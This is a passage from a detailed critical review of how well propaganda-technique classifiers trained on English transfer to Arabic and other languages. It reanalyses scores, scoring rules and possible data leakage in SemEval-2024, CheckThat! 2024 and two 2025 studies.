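The official measure, hierarchical F1, gives partial credit for a wrong label from the right family. The scoring program extends the true and predicted labels with all the groups and families above them, then computes precision, recall and F1 on the extended sets. *UkrMeme* (2026), which uses the same measure for Ukrainian memes, specifies that the counts are pooled over all texts and exclude the top of the hierarchy, which every technique shares.

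Suppose the correct label is name calling, which becomes {name calling, ad hominem, ethos}.

| Prediction | Extended prediction | Precision | Recall | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smears | Smears, ad hominem, ethos | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Ad hominem | Ad hominem, ethos | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Loaded language | Loaded language, pathos | 0/2 | 0/3 | 0 |

Ordinary F1 would be zero in all three cases. A system with low confidence in the exact technique can predict only its group, which scores higher here than predicting the wrong technique within that group.

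### Scores in four languages

The baseline program labels every text "smears", the most common technique across the four languages. The scores below are hierarchical F1 out of 100.

| Language | Teams | Baseline | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32 | 36.9 | 62.1 | 75.2 |
| Bulgarian | 19 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 56.8 |
| Macedonian | 19 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 51.2 |
| Arabic | 16 | 35.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 |

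All 16 teams that entered the Arabic test scored lower in Arabic than in English, by 13 to 48 points, with a median loss of 22. Teams that scored well in English did not always score well in Arabic. *CoT-based Data Augmentation Strategy for Persuasion Techniques Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that won in English with 75.2 but scored 36.0 in Arabic, almost the same as the baseline. The team with the smallest loss, fralak, came 25th in English and third in Arabic.

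Partial credit inflates the Arabic scores. Only 17 of the 100 Arabic texts contain smears, so the baseline would have an ordinary micro-F1 of about 15. Most of its actual score of 35.9 comes from partial credit for predicting ad hominem and ethos correctly.

A program that gave every Arabic text the labels loaded language and name calling would do better still. Counting the groups and families those labels belong to, it would output 500 labels. The published label counts and baseline score imply that at least 162 of these would be correct and that the true answers contain 285 labels. Its hierarchical F1 would therefore be at least 2 × 162 / (500 + 285), or 41.3, and at most about 46. This would have placed it fifth or better, and the best Arabic system beat it by at most 6 points. In English, the same two labels would score roughly 40, far below the winner's 75.2.

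### Translating the memes or reading them directly

Many teams used translate-test, running an English classifier on machine-translated memes. The table groups nine systems by how Dimitrov and colleagues describe them. They describe the last four as using multilingual models and mention no translation for them.

| System | Model | Translation into English | English | Bulgarian | Macedonian | Arabic |
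|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OtterlyObsessedWithSemantics | Large language model with a classifier | GPT-4 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 47.6 |
| HierarchyEverywhere | Hierarchical text classifier | Google | 64.3 | 46.8 | 41.7 | 40.5 |
| BCAmirs | RoBERTa | Google | 69.9 | 44.8 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| CLaC | BERT, XLM-R and mBERT | deep-translator | 57.8 | 44.9 | 39.5 | 38.1 |
| 914isthebest (the English winner) | RoBERTa and DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | 75.2 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 36.0 |
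| *Average of these five* | | | 67.4 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| NLPNCHU | XLM-R | – | 66.3 | 51.7 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| fralak | Multilingual sentence vectors | – | 55.7 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 42.8 |
| RDproj | XLM-R large | – | 64.3 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 41.1 |
| nowhash | LaBSE, a multilingual encoder | – | 64.1 | 48.6 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
| *Average of these four* | | | 62.6 | 50.2 | 46.3 | 43.0 |

The best system in all three new languages used translate-test, but it led XLM-R by only 0.1 points in Arabic. On average, the translate-test systems were 5 points better in English and 2 to 5 points worse in the other languages. This would make sense if English-only encoders have an advantage on original English text but lose more than that advantage when the text is translated. However, both groups are small, and the systems also differ in size, training data and thresholds.

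CLaC, the Concordia University team, clearly beat the baseline in every language except Arabic. *CLaC at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Nayak and Kosseim, 2024) describes the 2.2-point improvement in Arabic as not significant. But the system scored almost as well in Arabic as in Macedonian, where it beat the baseline by 9 points. The Arabic baseline is higher because smears occur in 17% of the Arabic texts and only about 10% of the Macedonian ones. The small improvement in Arabic is therefore weak evidence that translation from Arabic is especially difficult.

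### Three routes with the same model

Chaterjee, Pranjić and colleagues (2024), in *whatdoyoumeme at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, provide the most direct comparison. They used mBART-50, a multilingual translation model, with a classifier attached. For translate-train, they translated the English training and validation texts into each target language with the translation model NLLB-200 and fine-tuned a separate model on each translation. After the competition, they also tested their English-trained model on the target-language texts, both in the original and translated into English. This model scored 61.7 on the English test set.

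| Test language | Translate-train | Zero-shot | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 47.3 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Macedonian | 36.2 | 38.4 | 33.8 |
| Arabic | 42.4 | 37.8 | 36.4 |

Translate-train worked best for Arabic and placed fourth in the competition. Dimitrov and colleagues describe the submission as translate-test, but Chaterjee and colleagues list the translate-train results as their final scores. Translate-test never did better than zero-shot transfer. It may have been at a disadvantage because a multilingual model processed the English translations, while other teams could use a strong English-only encoder.

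These results come from single runs, and Chaterjee and colleagues suggest that random variation may explain the different order in Macedonian. For a score near 40 on 100 Arabic texts, the margin of error is roughly 6 to 8 points either way. Comparing methods on the same texts removes some of this uncertainty, but the 1.4-point gap between zero-shot transfer and translate-test is little evidence that either method is better.

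They translated the 500 English validation texts into Arabic, which changes the language but keeps the topics and labels, so their validation results help separate the effect of language from that of the memes.

| Training data | English validation texts in Arabic translation | Real Arabic memes |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 50.6 | 37.8 |
| English translated into Arabic | 56.4 | 42.4 |

The model scored 61.2 on the validation texts when trained and tested on the original English. Changing the language lowered the score by about 5 points with translate-train and 11 with zero-shot transfer. Moving from translated English memes to real Arabic ones lowered it by another 13 or 14 points with each method.

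The validation scores may be slightly too high because Chaterjee and colleagues also used the validation texts to choose their settings. This can't explain much of the difference, since the English model did just as well on the test set. Most of the loss with translate-train must come from differences between the English and Arabic memes that translation doesn't remove, such as topics, label frequencies, annotators' habits or native Arabic phrasing.

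### Slang, slogans and missing pictures

*BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* attributes the weak results outside English partly to Google Translate, but does not test this explanation. None of the comparisons above checked whether slang survived translation or compared machine translations with human ones.

Slogans are unlikely to explain much of the loss. About 10% of the English memes have the slogans label, but none of the Arabic test memes do, so a badly translated slogan can't have made a system miss that technique in Arabic. It could still have made a system miss another technique in the same words.

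The BCAmirs team also blames the missing pictures, because its best systems relied on GPT-4's descriptions of pictures. In the version of the task with pictures, adding these descriptions to RoBERTa's input raised its score on English development data from 66.7 to 69.9. But the English test texts also came without pictures, and the team still came second with 69.9. In the version with pictures, the team ranked first in Arabic with 52.6, but the baseline was also higher, at 48.6, so its lead was about 4 points, the same as without pictures.

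### Different label frequencies

Chaterjee and colleagues suggest that label shift lowered their scores. As evidence, they report that their models recognised rare techniques with high accuracy but did worse on common ones. However, this measure of accuracy also counts cases where a model correctly leaves a label out, so a model that never predicts a rare technique scores very well on it.

| Technique | Arabic texts that have it, of 100 | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of never predicting it |
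|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 8 | 92% | 92% |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 18 | 82% | 82% |
| Name calling | 26 | 73% | 74% |
| Loaded language | 24 | 61% | 76% |

The model was no better than this on any of the four techniques, so its high accuracy is not evidence that it recognised the rare ones. For loaded language, it misclassified 39 texts. Only 24 texts contain the technique, so at least 15 of the errors were false alarms.

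The published counts and rankings provide better evidence for label shift. The English memes average 1.66 labels each and the Arabic ones 1.30. Black-and-white fallacy, appeal to authority and slogans each occur in 10% to 13% of the English memes, but the Arabic set contains only one instance of any of them. Exaggeration or minimisation is more than three times as common in Arabic as in English. A model that has learned the English frequencies will tend to output too many labels for Arabic, and often the wrong ones.

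The translate-train model output too many labels in Arabic. Its recall of 60.0 and precision of 32.8 imply about 1.8 times as many labels as the annotators gave, counting groups and families. The corresponding model output about 1.1 times as many in English and slightly too few in Bulgarian and Macedonian. The winning Arabic system also output too many, about 1.5 times the annotators' number, while the models that Mittal and Nakov trained on English news in 2022 output too few. A higher threshold might have recovered some of the lost points, but the teams had no labelled Arabic memes for choosing one. Label shift can't be the whole explanation, because most systems did about as badly in Macedonian, where the number of labels per text is closer to the English figure.

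CLaC's thresholds may have made the problem worse, because Nayak and Kosseim chose a separate one for each technique using English validation data. The competition system's training data included English news from 2020 and three ChatGPT paraphrases of every text. To improve the system in a follow-up study, *Analyzing Persuasive Strategies in Meme Texts* (2024), they instead paraphrased only memes with the rarer techniques, until each of those techniques had roughly 1,500 examples. The English score rose from 57 to 62, but the scores in the other three languages fell.

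Nayak and Kosseim suggest that the larger, noisier training set prepared the model for noisy translations. They did not test this, and they had also changed the balance of techniques and the mix of news and memes. The result is also compatible with label shift, since making slogans and black-and-white fallacy more common in the training data makes it even less like the Arabic memes.

### Topics and the size of the test set

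The effect of differences in topic remains untested. The organisers looked for groups on the same broad subjects in each language but don't report how many memes cover each subject. Political memes in Arabic may also refer to people and events absent from the English training data.

The median drop of 22 points from English to Arabic is too large to be sampling error alone, even with a small Arabic test set. But 100 memes are too few to rank most of the Arabic systems, since third and tenth place are only 3.3 points apart. Newer collections of Arabic memes are much larger, though not all are labelled for this task. *ArPoMeme*, for instance, contains about 7,300 political memes labelled for ideology and polarisation instead of propaganda techniques.

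## English training data and an Arabic news test, 2024

The meme competition tested transfer on short captions, with labels for whole texts. Later in 2024, a task at CheckThat!, a yearly set of competitions on fact-checking tools, tested it on news and required participants to mark the exact spans where any of 23 techniques appeared. The organisers reused the labelled training articles from the 2023 European competition, which cover six of its nine languages, and provided new test sets in English, Arabic, Bulgarian, Portuguese and Slovene. Only English had both training articles and a new test set.

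The Mela team came first in Arabic with an mBERT model fine-tuned only on the English articles. In *Mela at CheckThat! 2024*, Nabhani and Riyadh (2024) conclude that this shows the potential of English labels for Arabic. Their micro-F1 of 30.1 is more than ten times the 2.8 that Mittal and Nakov got in 2022 by applying an mBERT trained on English news to Arabic tweets, but much of the improvement may come from the test set and the scoring.

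### The Arabic paragraphs and the span score

The Arabic test set has 1,642 paragraphs from 1,527 articles, drawn from the same kinds of sources as ArPro, and contains 2,197 labelled spans. According to Piskorski and colleagues, 60.9% of the spans are loaded language, 17.6% name calling and 7.3% exaggeration or minimisation, which leaves 14% for the other 20 techniques. In the other four test languages, loaded language makes up 15% to 26% of the spans.

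Piskorski and colleagues designed a lenient score because annotators usually agreed on the technique but placed the boundaries slightly differently. A prediction gets full credit if it is at most twice as long as the true span and covers at least half of it. If a prediction of that length covers less than half, the credit is the share of the true span that it covers. If a prediction is between two and four times as long as the true span, the credit is the share of the prediction that overlaps the true span. Longer predictions get no credit.

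The table applies this rule to a true span of ten characters. The last column gives each pair's F1 under the older measure, which *Evaluation of Propaganda Detection Tasks* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov) defines for the 2020 competition.

| Length of prediction | Characters in common | Credit, 2024 | F1, older measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
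| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 41 | 10 | 0 | 0.39 |

The tolerance for long predictions is useful to a model trained on English, where annotators tend to mark longer stretches than in Arabic.

The scorer then pairs predictions with true spans, best match first, and uses each only once. In the published pseudocode, it continues until either the predictions or the true spans run out, so it also pairs spans that have nothing in common. Such a pair adds a false positive but no false negative, so a wrong prediction and a missed span in the same article can count as one error instead of two.

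If the real scorer works this way, it can raise scores considerably. Let *T* be the total credit and *N* the average of the number of predictions and the number of true spans. Ordinary F1 is *T*/*N*, while this rule gives at most 2*T*/(*T* + *N*). A score of 30.1 could correspond to an ordinary F1 as low as 17.7. The same rule applied to every system, so it mainly undermines comparisons with scores from other competitions.

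### How one technique decided the ranking

Of the 23 teams that registered, two submitted results. The organisers added a baseline and, after the competition, an XLM-R model trained on the 2023 European corpus. That model would have ranked between about first and third on the 2023 test articles in each of the six training languages.

| System | Labelled training data | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
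| Mela, mBERT | English | 30.1 | 8.0 |
| UniBO, mDeBERTa | Six languages, plus translations | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| Organisers' XLM-R | 2023 European corpus | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Baseline, XLM-R base | None reported | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Mela's micro-F1 is almost three times UniBO's and more than ten times that of the organisers' XLM-R. With 2,197 spans, gaps this large can't be due to chance. But on macro-F1, the three systems are within 2.1 points of each other.

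Loaded language can produce this pattern almost by itself. Suppose a program marks 1,338 spans as loaded language, about as many as the annotators did, and marks no other technique. If 535 of those spans are correct, its F1 on loaded language is 40. Its micro-F1 over all techniques, calculated in the ordinary way, is 2 × 535 / (1,338 + 2,197), or 30.3, which would have beaten Mela. Because it recognises none of the other 22 techniques, its macro-F1 would be only 40/23, or 1.7.

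Mela's macro-F1 of 8.0 means that its model recognised some other techniques. Still, loaded language could account for all of its 1.2-point lead over UniBO on this measure. The lead is an average over 23 techniques, so the total difference is about 28 points of F1. If the two systems scored equally on every other technique, an F1 28 points higher on loaded language would give Mela the same lead.

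The macro-F1 scores are also sensitive to single predictions. Eleven of the 23 techniques have fewer than ten spans each in the Arabic test set, and straw man has only two or three. For a technique with two spans, one correct prediction and no wrong ones would raise its F1 from 0 to 67 and the macro-F1 by 2.9 points, more than the gap between Mela and the organisers' XLM-R.

XLM-R's micro-F1 is oddly lower than its macro-F1. The model must have missed most of the loaded language, produced a great many false predictions, or both. Piskorski and colleagues don't give the number of predictions, so the cause is unclear. The model had labels in more languages than Mela's and a generally stronger encoder, so neither the amount of labelled data nor encoder quality can explain why Mela won.

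### The same model on other Arabic texts

Access to Arabic labels may help explain Mela's result. Nabhani and Riyadh validated their model on 921 labelled Arabic texts from ArAIEval, the Arabic competition held the same year. The rules of the CheckThat! Lab (2024) allowed any annotated data, so the team could even have trained on Arabic labels. They don't say which choices they based on the validation texts. If they used them to decide, for example, when to stop training or how many spans to output, the system was not strictly zero-shot. Teams without Arabic labels find these choices the hardest to make.

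The model's micro-F1 on the validation texts was only 10.0. Nabhani and Riyadh suggest that differences in domain or distribution could explain the much higher test score. About a quarter of the validation texts are tweets, and the absence of tweets from the test set may have raised the score there somewhat. But the two sets have similar labels. By Hasanain and colleagues' counts, loaded language makes up 52% of the validation spans and 61% of the test spans. The test paragraphs also have fewer spans each, 1.3 against 2.2, which makes false positives more likely for a model that marks many spans.

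A change of scorer could explain more. ArAIEval used the older, stricter measure, and Nabhani and Riyadh may have used it on the validation texts, though they say only that all their scores come from a "modified F1". The same prediction can get three times as much credit under the new rule (see the fourth row of the table of span credits). The new scorer also pairs unrelated spans, which could raise the score further. Together, these differences could in principle turn a 10 into a 30 without any change in the model's predictions. But most predictions would not gain that much, so the scorer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

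The validation score also allows a more direct test of transfer. On the same 921 texts, the mBERT that Riyadh and Nabhani trained on Arabic labels for ArAIEval scored 26 with its last layer and 32 with its eighth. The English-trained model scored 10.0, apparently with the last layer, since Nabhani and Riyadh list trying other layers as future work. With the same encoder, training on English labels therefore gave less than 40% of the score from training on Arabic labels. If Nabhani and Riyadh used the more lenient scorer for the English-trained model, the real difference is even larger.

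The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the training settings differed and the Arabic training set had almost 7,000 texts from the same sources as the validation texts. But unlike the competition ranking, it keeps both the test texts and the encoder constant.

### Twenty-nine batches

Nabhani and Riyadh also report a validation score for each technique. The highest scores are for appeal to time (82.8), consequential oversimplification (69.0) and appeal to values (62.1). They conclude that the model detects these techniques more reliably, and suggest that techniques such as appeal to values are easier to detect because they are "more explicit and direct". The score for loaded language is only 18.6.

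These results would be remarkable for techniques with so few examples, but judging from the numbers, there may be another explanation. The table gives the scores for ten techniques, with Hasanain and colleagues' counts of each technique's spans in the validation set.

| Technique | Score | As a fraction | Validation spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to time | 82.76 | 24/29 | 6 |
| Consequential oversimplification | 68.97 | 20/29 | 11 |
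| Appeal to values | 62.07 | 18/29 | 24 |
| Red herring | 58.62 | 17/29 | 5 |
| Appeal to popularity | 55.17 | 16/29 | 4 |
| Whataboutism | 27.59 | 8/29 | 5 |
| Loaded language | 18.55 | – | 1,073 |
| Name calling | 12.57 | – | 330 |
| Guilt by association | 4.43 | – | 2 |
| Questioning the reputation | 0.00 | 0/29 | 128 |

The six highest scores are all multiples of 1/29, to the last digit reported. A random score with two decimals would match such a fraction about once in 300 times, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

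The 29 probably comes from the way the program processed the texts. Riyadh and Nabhani don't give the batch size for this system, but they used batches of 32 texts in their ArAIEval system, and at that size 921 texts make 29 batches. If the program scored each batch and averaged the 29 scores, a technique would get a whole multiple of 1/29 whenever every batch scored either 0 or 1. A batch could easily score 1 if the program gave full marks when neither the annotators nor the model had marked the technique. The reported score would then mostly reflect how often the technique was absent. The paper doesn't describe the averaging either, so this explanation is an inference.

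The Stuttgart team counted no English examples of appeal to time, consequential oversimplification, appeal to values or questioning the reputation in the 2023 version of the corpus. If this also holds for the slightly larger 2024 version, the model was trained without any examples of the three techniques on which it scored highest, and there would have been no reason for it to predict them. For each of these techniques, it would have scored 1 in every batch without the technique and 0 in every batch with it.

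The scores fit this account. Under it, the six spans of appeal to time would have to fall in five batches, the 11 spans of consequential oversimplification in nine, and the 24 spans of appeal to values in 11. Questioning the reputation, which scores zero, has 128 spans, enough for every batch to contain some.

Guilt by association shows the opposite effect. It has only two spans, so at least 27 batches don't contain it. With an overall score of 4.43, at most one of those batches can have scored 1, so the model must have wrongly marked the technique in almost all of them. On this reading, the scores for rare techniques mainly reflect how seldom the model predicted them.

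The older span measure does not give credit for absent spans in this way. Da San Martino and colleagues set precision to zero when a system makes no predictions, and recall to zero when there are no true spans. The full marks would therefore have to come from a convention in the team's own evaluation program. This probably has little effect on the overall validation score of 10.0, because an average batch has about 70 spans. It probably has little effect on the loaded language score either. That score, 18.6, is the most informative in the table, and it suggests that some knowledge of emotive wording transferred from English to Arabic, but not much.

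### UniBO's two stages

Gajo and colleagues, the Bologna team UniBO, instead trained on as many languages as possible. Besides the original labels in six languages, they used labels projected from English onto translations in Italian, Spanish, Russian, Slovene, Bulgarian and Portuguese. Three of the four new test languages thus had projected training data. Arabic, the fourth, had none, so its result depended entirely on transfer from other languages.

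The system has two stages, both based on the multilingual encoder mDeBERTa. In the first, a classifier decides whether a sentence contains any propaganda technique. In the second, 23 classifiers, one for each technique, label the words. The system then deletes all labelled spans from sentences the first classifier rejected. On held-out sentences, the first classifier found 85% of those with a technique, and 73% of the sentences it flagged contained one.

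With 23 classifiers working independently, the system produced so many spans that its files exceeded the submission website's 800-kilobyte limit. Gajo and colleagues raised the probability threshold in steps of 0.1 until the files fit, at 0.9. Hromadka and colleagues had found that a threshold of about 0.3 worked best for naming techniques in European news, so 0.9 was probably far too high. Gajo and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of predictions by giving words inside spans four times the weight of other words during training. But such weighting usually makes a model predict the rarer class more often, so it may have made the problem worse.

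On held-out data, the 23 classifiers had an average F1 of 14.0 without the translated sentences and 31.7 with them. The new weights and threshold lowered this to 19.2. *On the Automatic Multilingual Detection of Persuasion Techniques in the News* (Giordano, 2024), a thesis by a team member, gives slightly different figures for the first two averages, 16.8 and 33.6.

The gain from translation may be partly an artefact. Gajo and colleagues set aside a fifth of the original sentences for validation but translated all 24,514 English sentences. They don't mention removing the translations of the validation sentences from the training data. If they didn't remove them, the classifiers trained on translations of some of the sentences used to test them.

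The team also dropped six classifiers that had scored zero on the held-out data. According to Giordano, these were appeal to values, red herring, appeal to popularity, obfuscation, straw man and whataboutism. The first three are among Mela's five highest-scoring techniques, which is another reason to doubt that Mela's model could recognise them.

### Results in the other languages

Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* that UniBO ranked first in every language except Arabic. But it was the only team that entered the other four languages, so comparing it with the organisers' XLM-R is more useful than looking at its rank.

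| Test language | Projected labels in UniBO's training data | UniBO, micro-F1 | UniBO, macro-F1 | XLM-R, micro-F1 | XLM-R, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovene | Yes | 12.3 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| Bulgarian | Yes | 11.4 | 8.1 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| Portuguese | Yes | 10.7 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| English | Not needed | 9.2 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Arabic | No | 10.8 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.9 |

Both systems did badly in English, where UniBO's micro-F1 of 9.2 was its lowest in any language. A change of language can't be responsible, because English was the only test language with original training labels and had more of them than any other training language. The English test articles came from 80 outlets, and a quarter of the articles dealt with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which the training articles did not cover. The annotators also agreed with each other less in English than in the other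 languages. Loaded language makes up 17% of the labels in the English test articles, compared with 31% in the 2023 English training data.

UniBO's Arabic score of 10.8 is therefore hard to interpret. It is almost identical to the Portuguese score, even though the system had 24,514 projected Portuguese sentences and no Arabic ones. The projected labels may have contributed little, or the large share of loaded language may have made the Arabic test easier and hidden a loss from transfer. The organisers' XLM-R did much worse in Arabic than in the three other new languages, which suggests a difficulty with Arabic, but UniBO had no such drop.

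The Arabic test also happened to suit a model trained only on English, because the four techniques missing from the 2023 English data make up just 5% of the Arabic labels. They make up 12% of the labels in Bulgarian, about a fifth in Slovene and English, and a third in Portuguese. If Mela had entered its model in Portuguese, a third of the correct labels would probably have been impossible for it to predict, however well mBERT matched the two languages.

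## Two studies from 2025 that report strong multilingual results

Two papers from January 2025 report much better results than those from the competitions. *Multilingual Propaganda Detection* (Ragab, Mohamed and Medhat, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 99.61% from three multilingual models fine-tuned on Facebook posts in five languages. *MultiProp Framework* (Aldabbas, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports a micro-F1 of 50.1 on Arabic without any Arabic propaganda labels, compared with 31.5 for XLM-R.

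### Facebook posts about the war in Gaza

Ragab and colleagues used BiasFigNews, a corpus that grew out of FIGNEWS, a 2024 competition. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers collected public posts containing the word "Gaza" from verified Facebook accounts, dated 7 October 2023 to 31 January 2024. They kept the posts with the most likes, shares and comments around ten key events, 3,000 each in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi, and added machine translations into English and Arabic.

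One of the competing teams, Sina, labelled 12,000 of these posts. *Sina at FigNews 2024* (Duaibes, Jaber and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's annotators were ten master's students of law at Birzeit University. All were native Arabic speakers with good English, and they used the translations. They labelled each post as propaganda, not propaganda, unclear or not applicable.

This task is simpler than naming techniques, and it uses a different definition of propaganda. Duaibes and colleagues define it as misleading ideas or statements that can distort the truth or omit facts to promote an agenda, so it matters whether a post is true. The propaganda label also overlaps with the post's stance on the war. In the 1,800 posts that every team labelled, the number of teams that called a post biased against Palestine correlated at 0.74 with the number that called it propaganda. A model could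 therefore do well by recognising one side's arguments, which would help little on other topics.

### Copies of one post in training and test data

Ragab and colleagues fine-tuned three multilingual models, mBERT, XLM-R and mT5, the last of which produces its answer as text. Their label counts add up to 10,800, the size of the corpus without the posts set aside for measuring agreement. Two labels were rare, so the team used oversampling, which usually means repeating examples of the rarer labels until all labels are equally common.

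| Label | Posts | Rows after balancing | Average copies of each post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not propaganda | 7,098 | 7,098 | 1 |
| Propaganda | 3,301 | 7,098 | 2.2 |
| Unclear | 269 | 7,098 | 26 |
| Not applicable | 132 | 7,098 | 54 |

They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They describe the balancing before the split, and their balanced counts cover the whole dataset. If they worked in that order, copies of the same post ended up in both the training and the test data. This is a form of leakage, in which a model gets information about the test examples during training.

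In that case, almost every "unclear" or "not applicable" row in the test data would have an exact copy in the training data, as would about four in five "propaganda" rows. A program could reach about 95% accuracy by looking up each test post in the training data and repeating the label it finds there, or answering "not propaganda" if it finds nothing. It would be wrong only on the remaining fifth of the "propaganda" rows.

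| System | Accuracy without balancing | Accuracy with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 53.0 | 92.0 |
| XLM-R | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| mT5 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| "Not propaganda" for every post | about 66 | 25 |
| Looking up each post | about 66 | about 95 |

(The abstract gives 91.41% for XLM-R with balancing, but the results table and the conclusion give 89.51%.)

mBERT and XLM-R both score below the lookup program on the balanced data. On the unbalanced data, XLM-R seems to have learned nothing. Its precision of 47.20, recall of 68.70 and F1 of 55.95 are exactly the averages that result from answering "not propaganda" every time, if 68.70% of the test posts have that label. mBERT did worse than this constant answer. Ragab and colleagues conclude that balancing greatly improves both models. It may help somewhat, but to measure this they would have had to repeat posts only in the training data.

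The same mistake has produced impressive results in medicine. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) re-creates eleven studies that predicted premature births with near-perfect accuracy. The re-created models came close to the published scores only when the data was oversampled before it was split.

### Could mT5 really be 99% accurate?

Repeated posts can't explain mT5's result, because it scored 98.86% without balancing. That would be about 12 errors in 1,080 test posts.

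FIGNEWS offers no classifier scores for comparison because its teams competed at annotating posts, but agreement between annotators suggests how well a classifier could score. By Zaghouani and colleagues' count, Sina's annotators gave the same propaganda label to 85.7% of the posts they had in common. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 65.3 out of a maximum of 100. If each annotator made errors independently relative to some ideal set of labels, each would have matched those labels on about 92% of posts. A model that predicted the ideal labels perfectly would then agree with an annotator's labels only about 92% of the time. This estimate is rough, but it makes the reported 98.86% hard to believe.

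Ragab and colleagues attribute their model's high accuracy to mT5's text-to-text design, but the way they scored its output might also explain it. If their program scored each token in an answer separately instead of the answer as a whole, easy tokens such as the end marker would have raised the accuracy. They don't describe this part of the evaluation, so the cause remains unknown.

Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, got more ordinary results from the FIGNEWS posts. They labelled the English versions for seven categories of political bias and reached accuracies of 76.2% with BERT and 77.2% with RoBERTa. Seven categories are harder to separate than four, so the comparison is loose.

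Even an accurate model would have learned one team's view of propaganda. Sina's labels matched those of the other teams on only 48.1% of posts, with a kappa of 12.5. Sina labelled 31% of its posts as propaganda, compared with 46% for all teams together.

Translations are a less likely source of leakage. In SinaLab's *Bias Fignews*, the published version of the corpus, each post has one row, with its two translations in separate columns. The label counts suggest that Ragab and colleagues kept one row per post, so a post and its translation probably weren't on opposite sides of the split. However, they don't mention removing near-identical posts about the same event.

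They also didn't leave any language out of training, and they report no scores by language. They mention cross-lingual transfer only as a suggestion for future work. Their design could at best support a claim about classifying posts in a mixture of languages seen in training, and the probable leakage leaves even that claim unproven.

### MultiProp's data

Aldabbas and colleagues did test languages that had no propaganda labels in the training data. Their dataset, MultiProp, combines the Arabic tweets of 2022, the English news corpus of 2019 and the European articles of 2023. They reduced the labels to 18 techniques, removed texts that had none of them, and machine-translated some of the articles to get more examples, as in translate-train. The task is to name all the techniques in a text, which may be a tweet or a whole article.

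The German, French and Italian test sets are machine translations of the same 101 English articles. They test whether a model can handle the language, but not whether it can handle propaganda originally written in it. The Polish and Russian test articles are originals. The Arabic test set has 68 texts. Aldabbas and colleagues count 52 in the original tweet test set, so at least 16 of the 68 are apparently translated English articles.

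Some English test articles may also have been in the training data, because the 2023 competition reused older articles for its English training set. That set has 446 articles, and Da San Martino and colleagues count the same number in the training and test sets of the 2019 corpus combined. Adding the 2023 set to the training data would therefore probably bring in articles from the 2019 test set. Aldabbas and colleagues write that they handled overlapping data, but don't explain how. If any test articles remained in the training data, the leakage would extend to their German, French and Italian translations.

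### Meta-learning, step by step

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for weights that work well on the training examples. Meta-learning looks for weights that work well after a small further adjustment, so that the model can adapt to a new language with few examples. The version for languages without labels, MultiProp-ML, works roughly like this:

1. The researchers fine-tune each model on labelled English texts, which gives it a set of weights, θ.
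2. The program draws several small random sets of labelled texts in a helper language, here German. Each set is called a task.
3. For each task, it adjusts a copy of the weights slightly to reduce the error on that task: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). Here L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which it grows fastest, and α is the size of the adjustment.
4. It adds up the errors of the adjusted copies and changes the original weights θ to make this sum smaller.
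5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new tasks until the weights settle.
6. For Arabic, the model also labels texts itself. The program treats predictions with a confidence above 0.6 as if they were correct and uses them for further training.

Suppose an adjustment reduces the error on German from 0.5 to 0.4 for one set of weights and from 0.6 to 0.3 for another. Meta-learning would select the second set because its error is lower after the adjustment, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on German would select the first. The hope is that weights that adapt quickly to German also adapt quickly to Arabic.

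The risk in step 6 is that a model confident only about loaded language will mostly produce more examples of loaded language. Aldabbas and colleagues don't say whether the Arabic texts for this step came from outside the test set.

The few-shot version gives the program a small number of labelled examples in Arabic, German, French and Italian in place of the model's own guesses.

### Scores by language

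MultiProp's encoder ensemble joins the vectors of mBERT, XLM-R and an Arabic encoder with simpler word vectors. In the more successful version, five conventional classifiers then vote on each technique, with a probability threshold of 0.35. The table gives micro-F1 scores for this version, with and without meta-learning, and for single models. For these results, Aldabbas and colleagues used propaganda labels only in English and German.

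| Test language | Test texts | mBERT | XLM-R | Ensemble | Ensemble with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 101 | 35.1 | 36.1 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| German | 101, translated | 34.7 | 32.4 | 57.4 | 56.9 |
| French | 101, translated | 35.3 | 35.0 | 52.4 | 56.6 |
| Italian | 101, translated | 33.6 | 33.8 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| Polish | 45 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Russian | 48 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
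| Arabic | 68, partly translated | 26.3 | 31.5 | 48.8 | 50.1 |

The ensemble beats XLM-R by 17 points in Arabic and by 20 points in English, where no transfer is needed, so its advantage must come mainly from something other than better transfer. One possible source is the voting classifiers with their low threshold. When Aldabbas and colleagues put a neural network with a threshold of 0.5 before the classifiers, the same ensemble scored only 35.8 in Arabic and 42.6 in English.

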